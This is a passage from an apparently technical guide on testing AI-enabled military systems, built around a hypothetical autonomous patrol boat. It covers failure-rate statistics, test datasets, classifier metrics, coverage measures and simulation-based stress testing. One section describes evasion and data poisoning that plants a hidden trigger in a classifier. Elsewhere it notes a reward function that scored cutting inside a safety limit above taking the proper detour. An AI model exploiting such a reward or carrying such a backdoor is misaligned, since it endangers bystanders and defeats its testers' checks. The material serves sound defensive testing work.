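Strictly, the count of clean missions applies to only one version of the boat and restarts at zero when the developers change it. If they retrain the steering policy every month and four boats complete about 120 missions in that time, each version can show at most that many clean missions, which supports an upper limit on its failure rate of only about 1 in 40 missions. More years of testing at this pace would not lower that limit for any single version.

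Conventional software has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a repair can introduce a new fault, that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do, and that running the repaired program for a long time seemed to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair. But an engineer who changes one written rule can trace which functions use it, and may be able to argue that old trials of the radar software still count. Retraining may change every weight, so nobody can make that argument afterward.

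A system that keeps learning in service changes from one mission to the next. The Department of Defense guidebook for developmental testers gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be barely noticeable until the vehicle came to a brown field. Such a system can also lose what it originally learned about rare but important situations, because its daily work never includes them.

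### Missions like those in service

Testers have to sample missions in roughly the proportions the boat will meet in service. If it will spend a third of its service in fog, a third of its trials should be in fog too. Littlewood and Strigini considered this difficult even for conventional software, and they knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

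Test conditions never match service exactly, so testers rely on small differences having small effects. This is reasonable for a bridge, because one that holds ten tonnes will hold nine. But any software can respond abruptly to a tiny change, so Littlewood and Strigini ruled out this reasoning for it. When software follows written rules, testers can often find the thresholds, such as the boat's 500 metres, and run trials on either side, but nobody has a list of thresholds for a trained network. A slightly dirtier lens or a different shade of grey sea might raise the failure rate, and the guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions or trillions of combinations of conditions.

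An adaptive enemy undermines this condition more than anything else does. Suppose an unusual paint pattern makes the classifier label a fast attack boat as a trawler, and appears in one ordinary encounter in 100,000. Random trials would almost certainly miss it. An enemy who discovers it will paint every attack boat that way, making the failure routine. This problem isn't new either, since hackers have always looked for rare inputs that break ordinary software. But engineers can often fix a flaw in written code in isolation, whereas correcting a classifier usually means retraining it and restarting the count of trials.

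A boat's owners can also change its missions. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which aircrews later learned to use against moving vehicles. Trials of the original mission would not have covered moving targets.

Testers who deliberately choose difficult scenarios to find faults can't put the results into the formula, because the failure rate in those scenarios differs from the rate in service. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) is one attempt to connect the two rates.

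### Counting earlier evidence

The zero-failure formula leaves out everything that engineers knew before the trials. Bayesian statistics, which the guidebook recommends, includes that knowledge. An assessor estimates how likely various failure rates are before the trials (the prior) and updates those probabilities after each result. But the assessor has to specify the prior in more detail than anyone can justify, and with few or no failures to correct it, the unjustified detail can determine the conclusion.

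Zhao and colleagues reduce this risk with a conservative version. The assessor makes one limited statement, such as being 90 per cent sure that the boat meets a demanding engineering target, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. Let θ be that prior confidence, e the target failure rate and p the limit the navy wants to show. After n clean missions, the confidence that the boat is within the limit is at least

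θ(1 − e)ⁿ / [θ(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 missions and the target is 1 in 10,000, an assessor who starts 90 per cent sure that the system meets the target needs 830 clean missions to be 95 per cent confident that it meets the limit, compared with 2,995 from the zero-failure formula. An assessor who starts only 10 per cent sure needs 5,710. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. Their method required 69 million miles with a strong prior belief that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers and 476 million with a weak one, compared with RAND's estimate of 275 million.

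The reduction in testing is only as justified as the prior behind it. Zhao and colleagues consider a car with a simple safety system, free of machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A learned steering policy with no such backup gives much weaker grounds for a prior. Its developer could point to past successes, for which Littlewood and Strigini give a rule: if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would therefore justify 90 per cent. The rule assumes that the ninth project resembles the first eight, and that those eight were tested thoroughly enough to know that they succeeded.

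For a retrained model, the assessor must also say how likely it is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues worked this out for a car whose previous version had driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, it needs 19 million. At 80 per cent, it needs 170 million, far more than the old version needed, because the strong prior belief applied directly only to the old version.

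It is hard to see how an assessor could reach 99 per cent confidence that a retraining had made nothing worse. If the assessor had only the developer's record of retraining, Littlewood and Strigini's rule would require 98 retrainings in a row that made nothing worse. Regression tests and simulation could provide some of that confidence, but someone would still have to show that they catch the changes that matter.

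Evidence from earlier trials may count for much less when operating conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving. Given 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter driving helped less and less. The study kept the car itself unchanged and left software updates to future work.

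Salako and Muhammad showed that an assessor who is trying to be conservative can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions if the log records only that a classifier failed, and not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. The boat's testers should therefore record missed trawlers and false alarms separately.

### Stopping a trial early

In sequential testing, testers check results as they arrive and stop once they have enough evidence. One standard plan, devised by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, compares two possibilities. Suppose a good boat fails once in 1,000 missions and a bad one once in 100, and the navy accepts a risk of about 5 per cent of mistaking either for the other. Each mission without a failure counts slightly in the boat's favour, and one failure cancels about 254 such missions. The testers accept the boat if the first 326 missions all succeed,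 and reject it if a second failure comes within the first 185.

A test plan that stops at the second failure rejects a bad design quickly. A boat that fails one mission in ten will have its second failure after 20 missions on average, and the navy can save the cost of the rest. But the plan doesn't make it any quicker to prove that a boat is good. To keep the risk of accepting a boat that fails once in 100 missions to 5 per cent, any stopping rule must require at least 299 missions without a failure. Such a boat has more than a 5 per cent chance of completing a shorter run without failing.

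The method also assumes that the boat is the same at every look. Developers will want to retrain it after each failure and continue the test, but the combined results would then come from several different systems. Restarting the test after each retraining is better, but if enough versions are tested, one may pass by chance. Suppose the developers retrain ten times, never improve on a failure rate of 1 in 100, and put each version through a fresh test of 299 missions. The chance that at least one version passes is about 40 per cent. To judge a version that passes, the navy would need to know about the earlier failed attempts, so testers should report every version they tried.

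### Extrapolating from improvement

Reliability growth models account for developers fixing faults as they find them. A statistician fits a curve to the times between failures and uses it to estimate how reliable the program is after the latest repair. Littlewood and Strigini consider such estimates accurate in many cases, provided that the reliability is modest and testing resembles use.

Progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a military command and control program had run for 6,380 units of time by its 40th failure, when the model's estimate of the average time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure, the program had run for 74,364 units, nearly twelve times as long, but the estimate had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054. Butler and Finelli extended the curve for another program to the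 standard for airliners and found that its developers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to find.

For a retrained model, the curve depends on the assumption that retraining works like a repair, removing one fault and leaving other behaviour unchanged. But retraining that teaches the classifier to recognise small green ferries may also make it worse at recognising trawlers. Zhao and colleagues point out that a rising trend doesn't show that every update is an improvement. If the latest version is much worse than the one before, the curve will keep predicting improvement until the next failure. The guidebook recommends growth curves for judging a system's maturity, but warns that most of them ignore changes in the environment.

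The choice of what to count can also mislead. Developers of self-driving cars often track how often a human driver takes over, because takeovers are far more common than crashes. As the car improves, the driver may pay less attention or trust it too much and miss moments when it needs help, which lowers the count without making the car safer. An operator supervising several patrol boats could easily miss such moments too.

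Zhao and colleagues think growth models are better used to supply the prior belief in a Bayesian calculation, with fresh trials of the latest version to check that belief. The assessor would need evidence that the model's past predictions made with 99 per cent confidence were right about 99 per cent of the time. Researchers have rarely checked growth models at that level of confidence.

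## Testing the learned component on reserved data

One mission takes the patrol boat a whole night, but a computer can run the boat's vessel classifier on 10,000 photographs in minutes. Testers can therefore evaluate the classifier long before the navy installs it, provided they have labelled photographs that the developers didn't use to build it.

### Four datasets

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, which sets test procedures for models of this kind, divides the data into four sets.

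| Dataset | Purpose | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjusting the model's weights | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Choosing settings and checking progress during training | Developers, with access for testers |
| Test | Measuring the finished model | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Judging how the model copes with operational conditions | Testers only |

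The training, validation and test sets can all come from the same population of images, but the independent set must not share any examples with them. It must also represent real operations, including faulty inputs such as a camera frame half covered in spray. The programme manager and the test organisations appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data.

Developers who can see a test set tend to do well on it, even if they never train on it, because they can keep whichever version of the model scores best. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) reports test accuracy for five versions of a model saved during one training run on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of military vehicles. Accuracy ranged from 92.6 to 98.2 per cent and averaged 95.8. The top score is probably due partly to luck, and the paper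 warns that the best version may do worse on a blind dataset.

A related problem is that a model may already have been trained on published test images. Many developers start from a large model that someone else trained on pictures from the internet, and they may not know which pictures. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of image classifiers that includes military vehicles, notes that such models may have been trained on the study's public images but could not have been trained on its unpublished ones.

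A secret test set can still be unrealistic. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a common practice of setting aside 10 to 30 per cent of the developer's data for testing, some of it for independent testers. This can show whether a model has merely memorised its examples. But if all the developer's photographs come from one harbour in summer, the test photographs will too, and testers will need photographs from other harbours and seasons to learn how the classifier performs there. A camera that films a ferry for a minute also produces hundreds of nearly identical frames, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and some in the test set. Testers can avoid this by keeping all frames from one encounter in the same set.

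The manual requires the independent set to include both familiar and unfamiliar examples, to show whether the model can cope with changing conditions, but it doesn't specify how many should be unfamiliar. Suppose the classifier is right about 95 per cent of familiar photographs and 40 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Its combined score is 89.5 per cent if one photograph in ten is unfamiliar, and 67.5 per cent if half are. Testers should report the two results separately, because the combined score depends on the mix they choose.

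The independent set may also contain synthetic images, such as photographs with computer-generated fog. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI warns that a model trained on such images will work in the real world only if the images reproduce the real-world patterns the model relies on, and nobody knows in advance which patterns those will be. If developers and testers use the same fog generator, the test images will contain the same errors as the training images, and testers will not be able to detect them from the score.

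### Accuracy, precision and recall

Suppose the classifier must pick out fast attack boats from ordinary harbour traffic. Accuracy is the share of all vessels it sorts correctly, precision is the share of flagged vessels that are attack boats, and recall is the share of attack boats it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless vessels it flags.

Recall and the false alarm rate each describe one kind of vessel, so they don't depend on how many of each kind the testers include. Precision does. If π is the share of attack boats, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then

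precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

The table shows how a classifier with 95 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false alarm rate performs on 10,000 vessels.

| Share of attack boats | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |

The classifier is the same in every row. A developer who tested it on equal numbers of attack boats and harmless vessels could truthfully report 99 per cent precision. But where only 1 vessel in 100 is an attack boat, the operator ashore would find about half of its alarms false. Accuracy does not reveal this problem, because the classifier would still score 98.96 per cent, slightly less than the 99 per cent that a program would score by never raising an alarm.

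Measuring recall takes many attack boats, so testers have good reason to put more in the test set than will ever appear in the harbour. They can then calculate precision for the traffic they expect. To reach 90 per cent precision when 1 vessel in 100 is an attack boat, the classifier would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 940. By the zero-failure formula, testers can show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 if the classifier raises no false alarms on 2,995 harmless vessels. These have to be separate encounters rather than successive frames of the same yacht.

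Developers can usually increase recall by lowering the classifier's alarm threshold, but this also produces more false alarms. A common combined score, F1, gives precision and recall equal weight, but the Department of Defense guidebook on AI says commanders seldom care about the two equally. It asks testers to check that the score the developers optimised reflects what users need.

An average over several classes can hide poor performance on one of them. If the classifier recognises 882 of 900 ferries and 50 of 100 attack boats, its recall over all the vessels is 93 per cent. Averaging the recall of the two classes instead gives 74 per cent, which makes the problem easier to notice. Testers should also report the 50 per cent for attack boats separately.

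### When the surroundings change

The calculation above assumes that recall and the false alarm rate stay the same at sea, but they may not. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this with images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can map the ground at night and through cloud. Shaya trained a modern image network on MSTAR's ten types of military vehicle, and it identified 99.1 per cent of the test images correctly. He then blacked out the centre of every image, leaving only a 16-pixel border of ground, and trained and tested the network again. It still identified 73.3 per cent correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Researchers had known of this weakness in MSTAR for about 20 years.

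A newer set of radar images, ATRNet-STAR, covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of terrain. Shaya trained the network on the two simplest scenes. It scored 96.8 per cent on reserved images from those scenes and 22.8 per cent on images from three new ones. Removing the background from the images raised the second score to 30.8 per cent, so the background accounted for only a small part of the drop. A network that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images scored 16.8 per cent on the new scenes.

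This is a severe change of scene, and Shaya tried only one training recipe for each of the two main networks. But the 96.8 per cent came from images the network hadn't trained on, so a developer could have presented it as a fair test result. Work on ordinary photographs supports this. *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios* (Silva, Remer and colleagues, 2026) compared four types of network on 84,835 images of vehicles in Brazil and found that a change in the source of the images mattered more than the choice of network.

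Few published tests use unpublished military images. One that does comes from STORE, a European Defence Fund project whose partners filmed tanks, other vehicles and people at a French military site and a Norwegian test facility. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues ran eight families of publicly available detection models on 3,316 frames from 80 of these videos (*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, 2026). The models only had to find each object and label it a person or a vehicle. The best reached an average precision of 29.3 per cent. This score summarises precision across different levels of recall, and counts a detection only if the model's box around the object overlaps the correct box enough.

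Extra training on civilian drone footage raised that model's score on the military drone footage from 18.7 to 25.8 per cent, but lowered its score on ground-level footage from 29.7 to 21.9 per cent. The figures don't show how well a purpose-built military system would perform, because nobody had trained these models on the STORE images. The scoring was also sometimes harsh, since a box that left out a tank's gun barrel could count as a miss. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need training images from the military setting.

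A test result is easy to misread when the model was trained on the exact targets used in the test. Before a demonstration in the US Army's Ivy Sting 2 exercise, soldiers spent a week training recognition models on the old vehicles that the range uses as targets. Their commander said the AI did well on single targets, according to ExecutiveGov. The exercise could show that a recognition result can start a fire mission, but it could provide little evidence of how the models would perform against a camouflaged tank elsewhere.

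### Measuring what the data cover

Testers want to find such gaps before the boat encounters them in operation. The Department of Defense manual suggests two kinds of measure. One assesses how similar the test data are to the training data, and the other identifies which combinations of features are missing.

To look for missing combinations, testers first describe each photograph by a few features. Suppose they use four types of vessel, three levels of light (day, dusk and night) and three kinds of weather (clear, rain and fog). These features form 33 possible pairs: 12 of vessel and light, 12 of vessel and weather, and 9 of light and weather. If the training set has no trawlers at night, no warships in fog and no fog at night, it covers 30 of the 33 pairs, or 91 per cent. In general, the coverage of a dataset D is

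coverage = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

where Dₜ is the set of combinations of t features that appear in the data and Uₜ the set of all valid ones. A dataset can cover every pair and still lack a combination of three, such as a trawler in rain at dusk.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted this measure to compare two datasets by counting the combinations in one that are missing from the other. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, tried it on handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by its digit, whether that digit normally contains a closed loop, how dense the image was, and its position on a map of overall appearance that another network had produced. An image counted as uncovered if any of its six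 pairs of feature values was absent from the training data.

At every angle, the network did worse on the uncovered images. It identified 96 per cent of covered digits and 81 per cent of uncovered ones at 15 degrees, and 49 and 18 per cent at 45 degrees. The measure can therefore help testers pick out hard examples, but it was much worse at showing how far performance would fall. The share of the test set's pairs that were missing from training stayed between 5 and 10 per cent at every angle, while accuracy fell from 95 per cent to 17. Even on the covered images, accuracy was poor at 45 degrees, compared with 99 per cent for upright digits. When Cody and colleagues left out the map of appearance, the link between coverage and error disappeared, so the measure's usefulness depends heavily on choosing the right features.

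In a talk of the same title, Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) describe a more realistic case, a model that recognises aircraft in overhead images of California. The model did worse in the north of the state when trained on the south, but had no such trouble in the south when trained on the north. The northern images contained 98 per cent of the combinations found in the southern images, while the southern images contained only 88 per cent of the combinations found in the northern ones. Performance therefore dropped where coverage was lower, although this is a single pair of regions.

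A single photograph of a trawler at night is enough to count the combination of "trawler" and "night" as covered. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that one test of a combination can expose a fault in ordinary software, but a model learns from repetition. In a pilot study with one public dataset and several simple learning methods, they examined how often each combination appears. Uneven numbers sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, and adding more data didn't always help. It isn't yet possible to tell a developer how many photographs of trawlers at night are enough.

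Testers can measure how similar images are without listing their features. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, placing images it treats as alike close together, and testers look for images with few near neighbours. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, the documentation for one such tool, warns that the results depend on the network. A network that handles infrared images badly may place very different ones close together. One of the tool's settings flags a fixed percentage of images as isolated, which helps testers decide what to photograph next but can't show that a dataset is good enough.

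The difference between training and test conditions can sometimes be measured physically. In a second experiment, Shaya varied the downward angle at which the radar imaged the vehicles, keeping the number of training images constant. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45.

Shaya then filled in most of the gaps. Thirty of the 40 vehicle types now had training images at the test angle, and the other ten had none closer than 45 degrees. Accuracy on those ten fell to 9.0 per cent, from 22.4 per cent when no vehicle had images at that angle. The network mislabelled 89.5 per cent of their images as one of the thirty types it had seen from that angle. Improving a dataset's coverage can therefore make the remaining gaps more dangerous. He suggests sending an image to a human analyst when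 the system has no training example of a candidate vehicle from a nearby angle.

### Deception and poisoned data

A random sample of harbour traffic does not include anyone trying to fool the classifier, so testers have to examine evasion separately. Evasion means deliberately changing an object or image so that a model misreads it. The Department of Defense manual requires live-fire testing to cover evasion, interrogation (querying a model to learn about it) and extraction (retrieving information).

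Keeping the boat's model secret gives only partial protection, because a deception that works on one model can also work on another with a different design. An enemy might therefore develop the deception using its own model. Lanus and colleagues take this transfer between models as a sign of weakness in the data rather than in the learning method. Coverage measures are little help, because a trawler with a misleading paint pattern on a clear day still counts as a trawler on a clear day. Cody and colleagues mention this criticism of coverage, but their experiment addresses only a separate one, about ordinary images.

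The result of an evasion test depends on how much the attacking team knew, what it could alter and how long it had. If the team fails, testers have learned that the classifier resisted that team. As with other deliberately difficult tests, they can't use the result to estimate how often the classifier will fail in service.

Poisoning happens before training, when someone tampers with the data. It may make the model less accurate, which a clean test set should reveal. It may also train the model to make one particular mistake when an image contains a rare mark, without changing its other answers. Such a model could score 95 per cent on reserved photographs if none of them contained the mark. If the tampering took place before the data was split into training and test sets, the test set may contain the same false labels, so that the model's mistakes count as correct answers. Testers need to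 know who collected and labelled the images and who could alter them afterwards, and they have good reason to collect some of the test images themselves.

### From the model to the boat

The computer on the boat may be too small to run the model the testers measured. Developers can compress the model to fit, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits, but the rounding can change its answers on borderline images. Recall for a rare class might drop while overall accuracy hardly changes, so testers should run the compressed version on the reserved photographs again and score each class separately. The manual tells testers to consider these effects when they evaluate the installed model.

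The classifier also has to work with other software on the boat. The test photographs may show each vessel centred, but at sea another program has to find the vessel first and cut it out of a wider picture. If that program finds 90 per cent of small boats and the classifier recognises 95 per cent of those, the two together recognise about 86 per cent. The result could be worse if the program cuts off part of the hull. The steering software, which uses the classifier's labels, may also respond badly to a label that keeps switching between trawler and yacht, even if most of the labels are right.

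None of these scores measures the consequences of an error. Each misclassification counts as one error, whether it is mistaking a ferry for a yacht, which may not change the boat's course, or mistaking a trawler with its nets out for an ordinary motor vessel, which can lead to a collision. The manual requires testers to evaluate the consequences of errors in the integrated system, where they can see whether another sensor catches the mistake and how much time is left to turn.

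Reserved photographs are also of little use for judging the learned steering policy. Whether a turn of the rudder is good depends on what happens over the next few minutes, so it has no correct label of the kind a photograph of a trawler has. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI calls the reward function, the formula that awards points during training, the natural measure of such a policy. But the patrol boat's reward function gave a better score for cutting inside the 500-metre limit than for taking the proper detour, so testers need other measures too. They have to put the policy through whole encounters and record how close the boat comes to other vessels.

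## Scenario-based testing and simulation

Before testing the patrol boat in whole encounters, testers choose which encounters to run and write each one up as a scenario, which specifies the mission, environment, other actors, starting conditions and success criteria. They run most scenarios in simulation, where they can repeat a near-collision exactly without endangering anyone.

### From a mission to scenarios

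Testers begin by breaking the mission into tasks. For the patrol boat, "watch the approaches until dawn" breaks down into following a route, detecting vessels, classifying them, giving way, reporting to the operator and returning to the berth. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems advises testers to break down the system as well, into parts such as sensors, perception, planning and control, so that they can concentrate on one at a time.

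Next they list the factors that could change the result of a task and choose a few levels for each. For giving way, the list might look like this.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Other vessel | Ferry, trawler, yacht, warship |
| Direction of approach | Ahead, starboard, port, astern |
| Other vessel's speed | 2, 5, 10 or 15 metres per second |
| Further vessels nearby | 0, 1, 3 or 6 |
| Visibility | Clear, haze, rain, fog |
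| Light | Day, dusk, night, low sun |
| Wave height | 0, 0.5, 1 or 2 metres |
| Radio link to the operator | Good, delayed, intermittent, lost |

Each choice leaves something out. The boat might fail only when the other vessel moves at 12 metres per second, which isn't one of the levels. The tide isn't on the list, so every run will use whatever value the simulator's programmers gave it.

Testers then define success in numbers, preferably before they see any results. Distance alone is a poor criterion, because a boat that turned away from all traffic would always pass. According to the guidebook, how a system carries out a task can matter too, since allies and bystanders have to work around it. The testers might therefore require the boat to stay at least 500 metres from the other vessel, begin its turn at least 90 seconds before the closest approach, make the turn large enough for the other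 skipper to notice, and return to its patrol route within ten minutes. The collision regulations are vague on such points. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory are developing measures for scoring how uncrewed vessels behave under the regulations.

### Covering the combinations

The eight factors give 4⁸, or 65,536, scenarios. If each takes ten minutes and the boat's software can't run faster than real time, one computer would need 455 days, and 100 computers would need less than five. But two more factors with four levels each would raise the total to more than a million scenarios, and the guidebook lists ten factors for the weather alone.

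Testers can reduce the number of runs by covering every pair of levels instead of every full combination, as with the features of the classifier's photographs. Eight factors form 28 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, such as fog with a trawler, so there are 448 combinations to cover. Each run covers 28 of them, one for each pair of factors, so the plan needs at least 448 / 28 = 16 runs. A 16-run plan would have to include each combination exactly once, which is possible for five factors with four levels but not for eight. In practice, testers need a few dozen runs.

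This saves a lot of time, but the plan may miss failures that need three or more conditions at once. The eight factors form 56 groups of three, each with 64 combinations, or 3,584 in total. Thirty runs can cover at most 30 × 56 = 1,680 of these combinations, less than half. For example, the boat might fail only when it meets a trawler in fog with the radio link down. The plan will include each pair of these conditions, but perhaps in three separate runs that all succeed.

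A combination of conditions can also count as covered after one easy run. The only test with a trawler in fog may use a slow one that would have passed a kilometre away even if the boat had done nothing. For a trained policy, one success is weak evidence that it would avoid a trawler 200 metres closer. Unless testers make timing a factor, the plan may never include a yacht that turns just after the boat begins its own turn.

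### Designed experiments

Testers use pairwise plans to look for faults and designed experiments to measure how much each factor matters. A designed experiment varies several factors together in a pattern that lets testers separate their effects. The guidebook includes designed experiments among the "scientific test and analysis techniques" that Pentagon regulations require.

Suppose testers measure the boat's closest approach to another vessel at two speeds and in two kinds of visibility.

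| | Other vessel at 5 m/s | Other vessel at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 640 m | 600 m |
| Fog | 610 m | 310 m |

A tester who changed one factor at a time would find that higher speed reduces the distance by 40 metres and fog reduces it by 30, and might expect a distance of 570 metres with both. The actual distance is 310 metres. The extra 260-metre reduction comes from an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Here the radar may detect vessels later in fog, which matters much more when they are fast.

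With two levels for each of the eight factors, a full experiment takes 256 runs. A standard 16-run design can estimate each factor's individual effect if interactions among three or more factors are small. The 28 possible two-factor interactions fall into seven groups of four, and the design can't separate the interactions within a group. If one group shows a large effect, the testers add runs to find out which of its four interactions is responsible. The guidebook recommends building each batch of tests on the last in this way.

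Testers can also fit a formula, known as a surrogate model, to the results and use it to predict performance in scenarios they haven't run. This works best when performance changes smoothly from one scenario to the next. If a trained policy fails only in a small region between the tested points, the formula will probably miss it.

Repeating a run is useful at sea, where wind and waves differ each time, but a simulation that starts from the same settings and random numbers normally gives the same result. According to the guidebook, testers can't characterise a system by repeating one set of conditions, and it is better to spread the runs across many conditions.

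### Searching for a boundary

Other methods use each result to choose the next scenario. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool, developed at Johns Hopkins, helps test ranges choose which live tests to run when they can run only a few. Engineers installed it at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Keyport, Washington. The tool looks for performance boundaries, places where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in performance (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017, *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*). For the patrol boat, moving a freighter's starting position by 50 metres might turn a safe pass into a dangerous one. Testers learn more from scenarios near these boundaries than from those in which the boat is almost certain to succeed or fail.

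The tool works in five steps:

1. Test designers list the factors and their ranges, which describe the environment, the mission and the vehicle.
2. The tool runs some of the possible scenarios in simulation, using the vehicle's autonomy software, and records the scores.
3. It fits a Gaussian process to the scores. This statistical model estimates the score of any scenario the tool hasn't run, how steeply the score changes around it, and how uncertain the estimate is.
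4. It runs new scenarios where the slope and the uncertainty are high, adds the results and fits the model again. If it used only the slope, it would stay near the first boundary it found. If it used only the uncertainty, it would spread the scenarios evenly.
5. After the search, a clustering program groups the scenarios by type of result. Where two scenarios are close together but belong to different groups, there is a boundary between them, and testers can choose live tests from such pairs.

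Mullins and colleagues tried the tool on a simulated undersea vehicle that had to reach a goal on the far side of a two-kilometre area and get back to a recovery point before its battery ran out. Three square obstacles, each 400 metres across, could be anywhere in the area, and their east and north positions were the test's six factors. The vehicle detected obstacles with a forward-looking sonar and turned back if it estimated that the remaining journey would use more charge than it had. The team gave each run two scores, one for whether the vehicle reached the goal and one for whether it returned safely. They gave the vehicle simple decision rules so that there would be boundaries to find.

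The published measurements come from mathematical test functions with known boundaries, not from the undersea vehicle. The search covered nearly all of the boundary with fewer than half as many samples as Latin hypercube sampling, a standard way of spreading samples across the range of every factor. Mullins and colleagues tested the clustering step separately, using 5,000 evenly spread samples of a function with two factors and sharp boundaries. One method found 87.7 per cent of the samples near a boundary, with no false positives. With a third factor, it found only 60.5 per cent, even with 15,000 samples. A second method found 89.2 per cent with three factors, but about one in six of the samples it identified was not near a boundary.

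The number of runs needed still grows exponentially with the number of factors, although Mullins and colleagues found that their search continued to do better than sampling evenly. A Gaussian process also relies on similar scenarios having similar scores. That suits a vehicle that turns back at a fixed battery level, but a trained policy may fail in many small regions, and the search could miss one that lies between its samples. Testers need to repeat the search after each retraining, because the boundaries may have moved.

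### Searching for the likeliest failure

Testers can almost always make a system fail. A simulated speedboat that chases an autonomous patrol boat will eventually hit it, but the patrol boat's designers would learn little from the collision. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) therefore searched for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure.

The simulation advances in short steps. At each step, an adversary program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another vessel, and a statistical model gives the probability of that disturbance. The adversary earns points as follows:

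- at each step, the logarithm of the disturbance's probability
- at the end, a fixed bonus if the system has failed
- if it hasn't failed, a penalty equal to the miss distance, so that near misses score better than wide ones

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most probable sequence that ends in failure gets the best score. Suppose the boat hits a yacht after the yacht makes three slightly unusual turns, each with a probability of 0.1. Together the turns have a probability of 0.001, whose natural logarithm is −6.9. If one violent turn with a probability of 0.0001 causes the collision instead, the logarithm is −9.2, so the three slightly unusual turns score higher.

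Lee and colleagues used a tree search, which treats each choice of disturbance as a branch. It runs more simulations along branches that have scored well, but also tries less explored ones. The search needs to control only the seed, the number from which a simulator generates its random events, so it can test software that a company supplies as a file that testers cannot inspect.

Researchers used a simulation-based search to test prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 simulations for each, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, using 1,000 for each. In a comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none.

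In some of the three-aircraft encounters, ACAS X instructed all three pilots to climb at the same rate, so the aircraft converged without vertical separation. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it. When a search found no near-collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the program had missed one.

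The search also depends on its model of which events are likely. The simulated sensors had no errors, and the simulated pilots always obeyed instructions after a fixed delay. They didn't receive the early traffic warnings that real pilots get, so some of the sudden manoeuvres the search found were even less likely than the model estimated. For a naval boat, testers would need a similar model of how yachts and trawlers move, and they would find it much harder to assign probabilities to the choices of an enemy who is trying to cause a failure.

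Another version of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for cases in which one fails and the other doesn't. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best sequences from each, 27,000 in all. In 28 of these, ACAS X had a near-collision that TCAS, the older system, avoided. A search in the other direction found 39 in which TCAS failed and ACAS X didn't. Each time the patrol boat's policy is retrained, testers could use this method to compare it with the previous version and look for encounters that the old policy handled safely and the new one doesn't. Average scores can hide such regressions.

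Later work extended the approach to other vehicles and search methods. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied it to self-driving cars, using an adversary trained by deep reinforcement learning. The adversary found likelier failures than tree search did, and did so more efficiently. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested aircraft navigation software with a modified tree search, which found more failures, and likelier ones, than the methods they compared it with.

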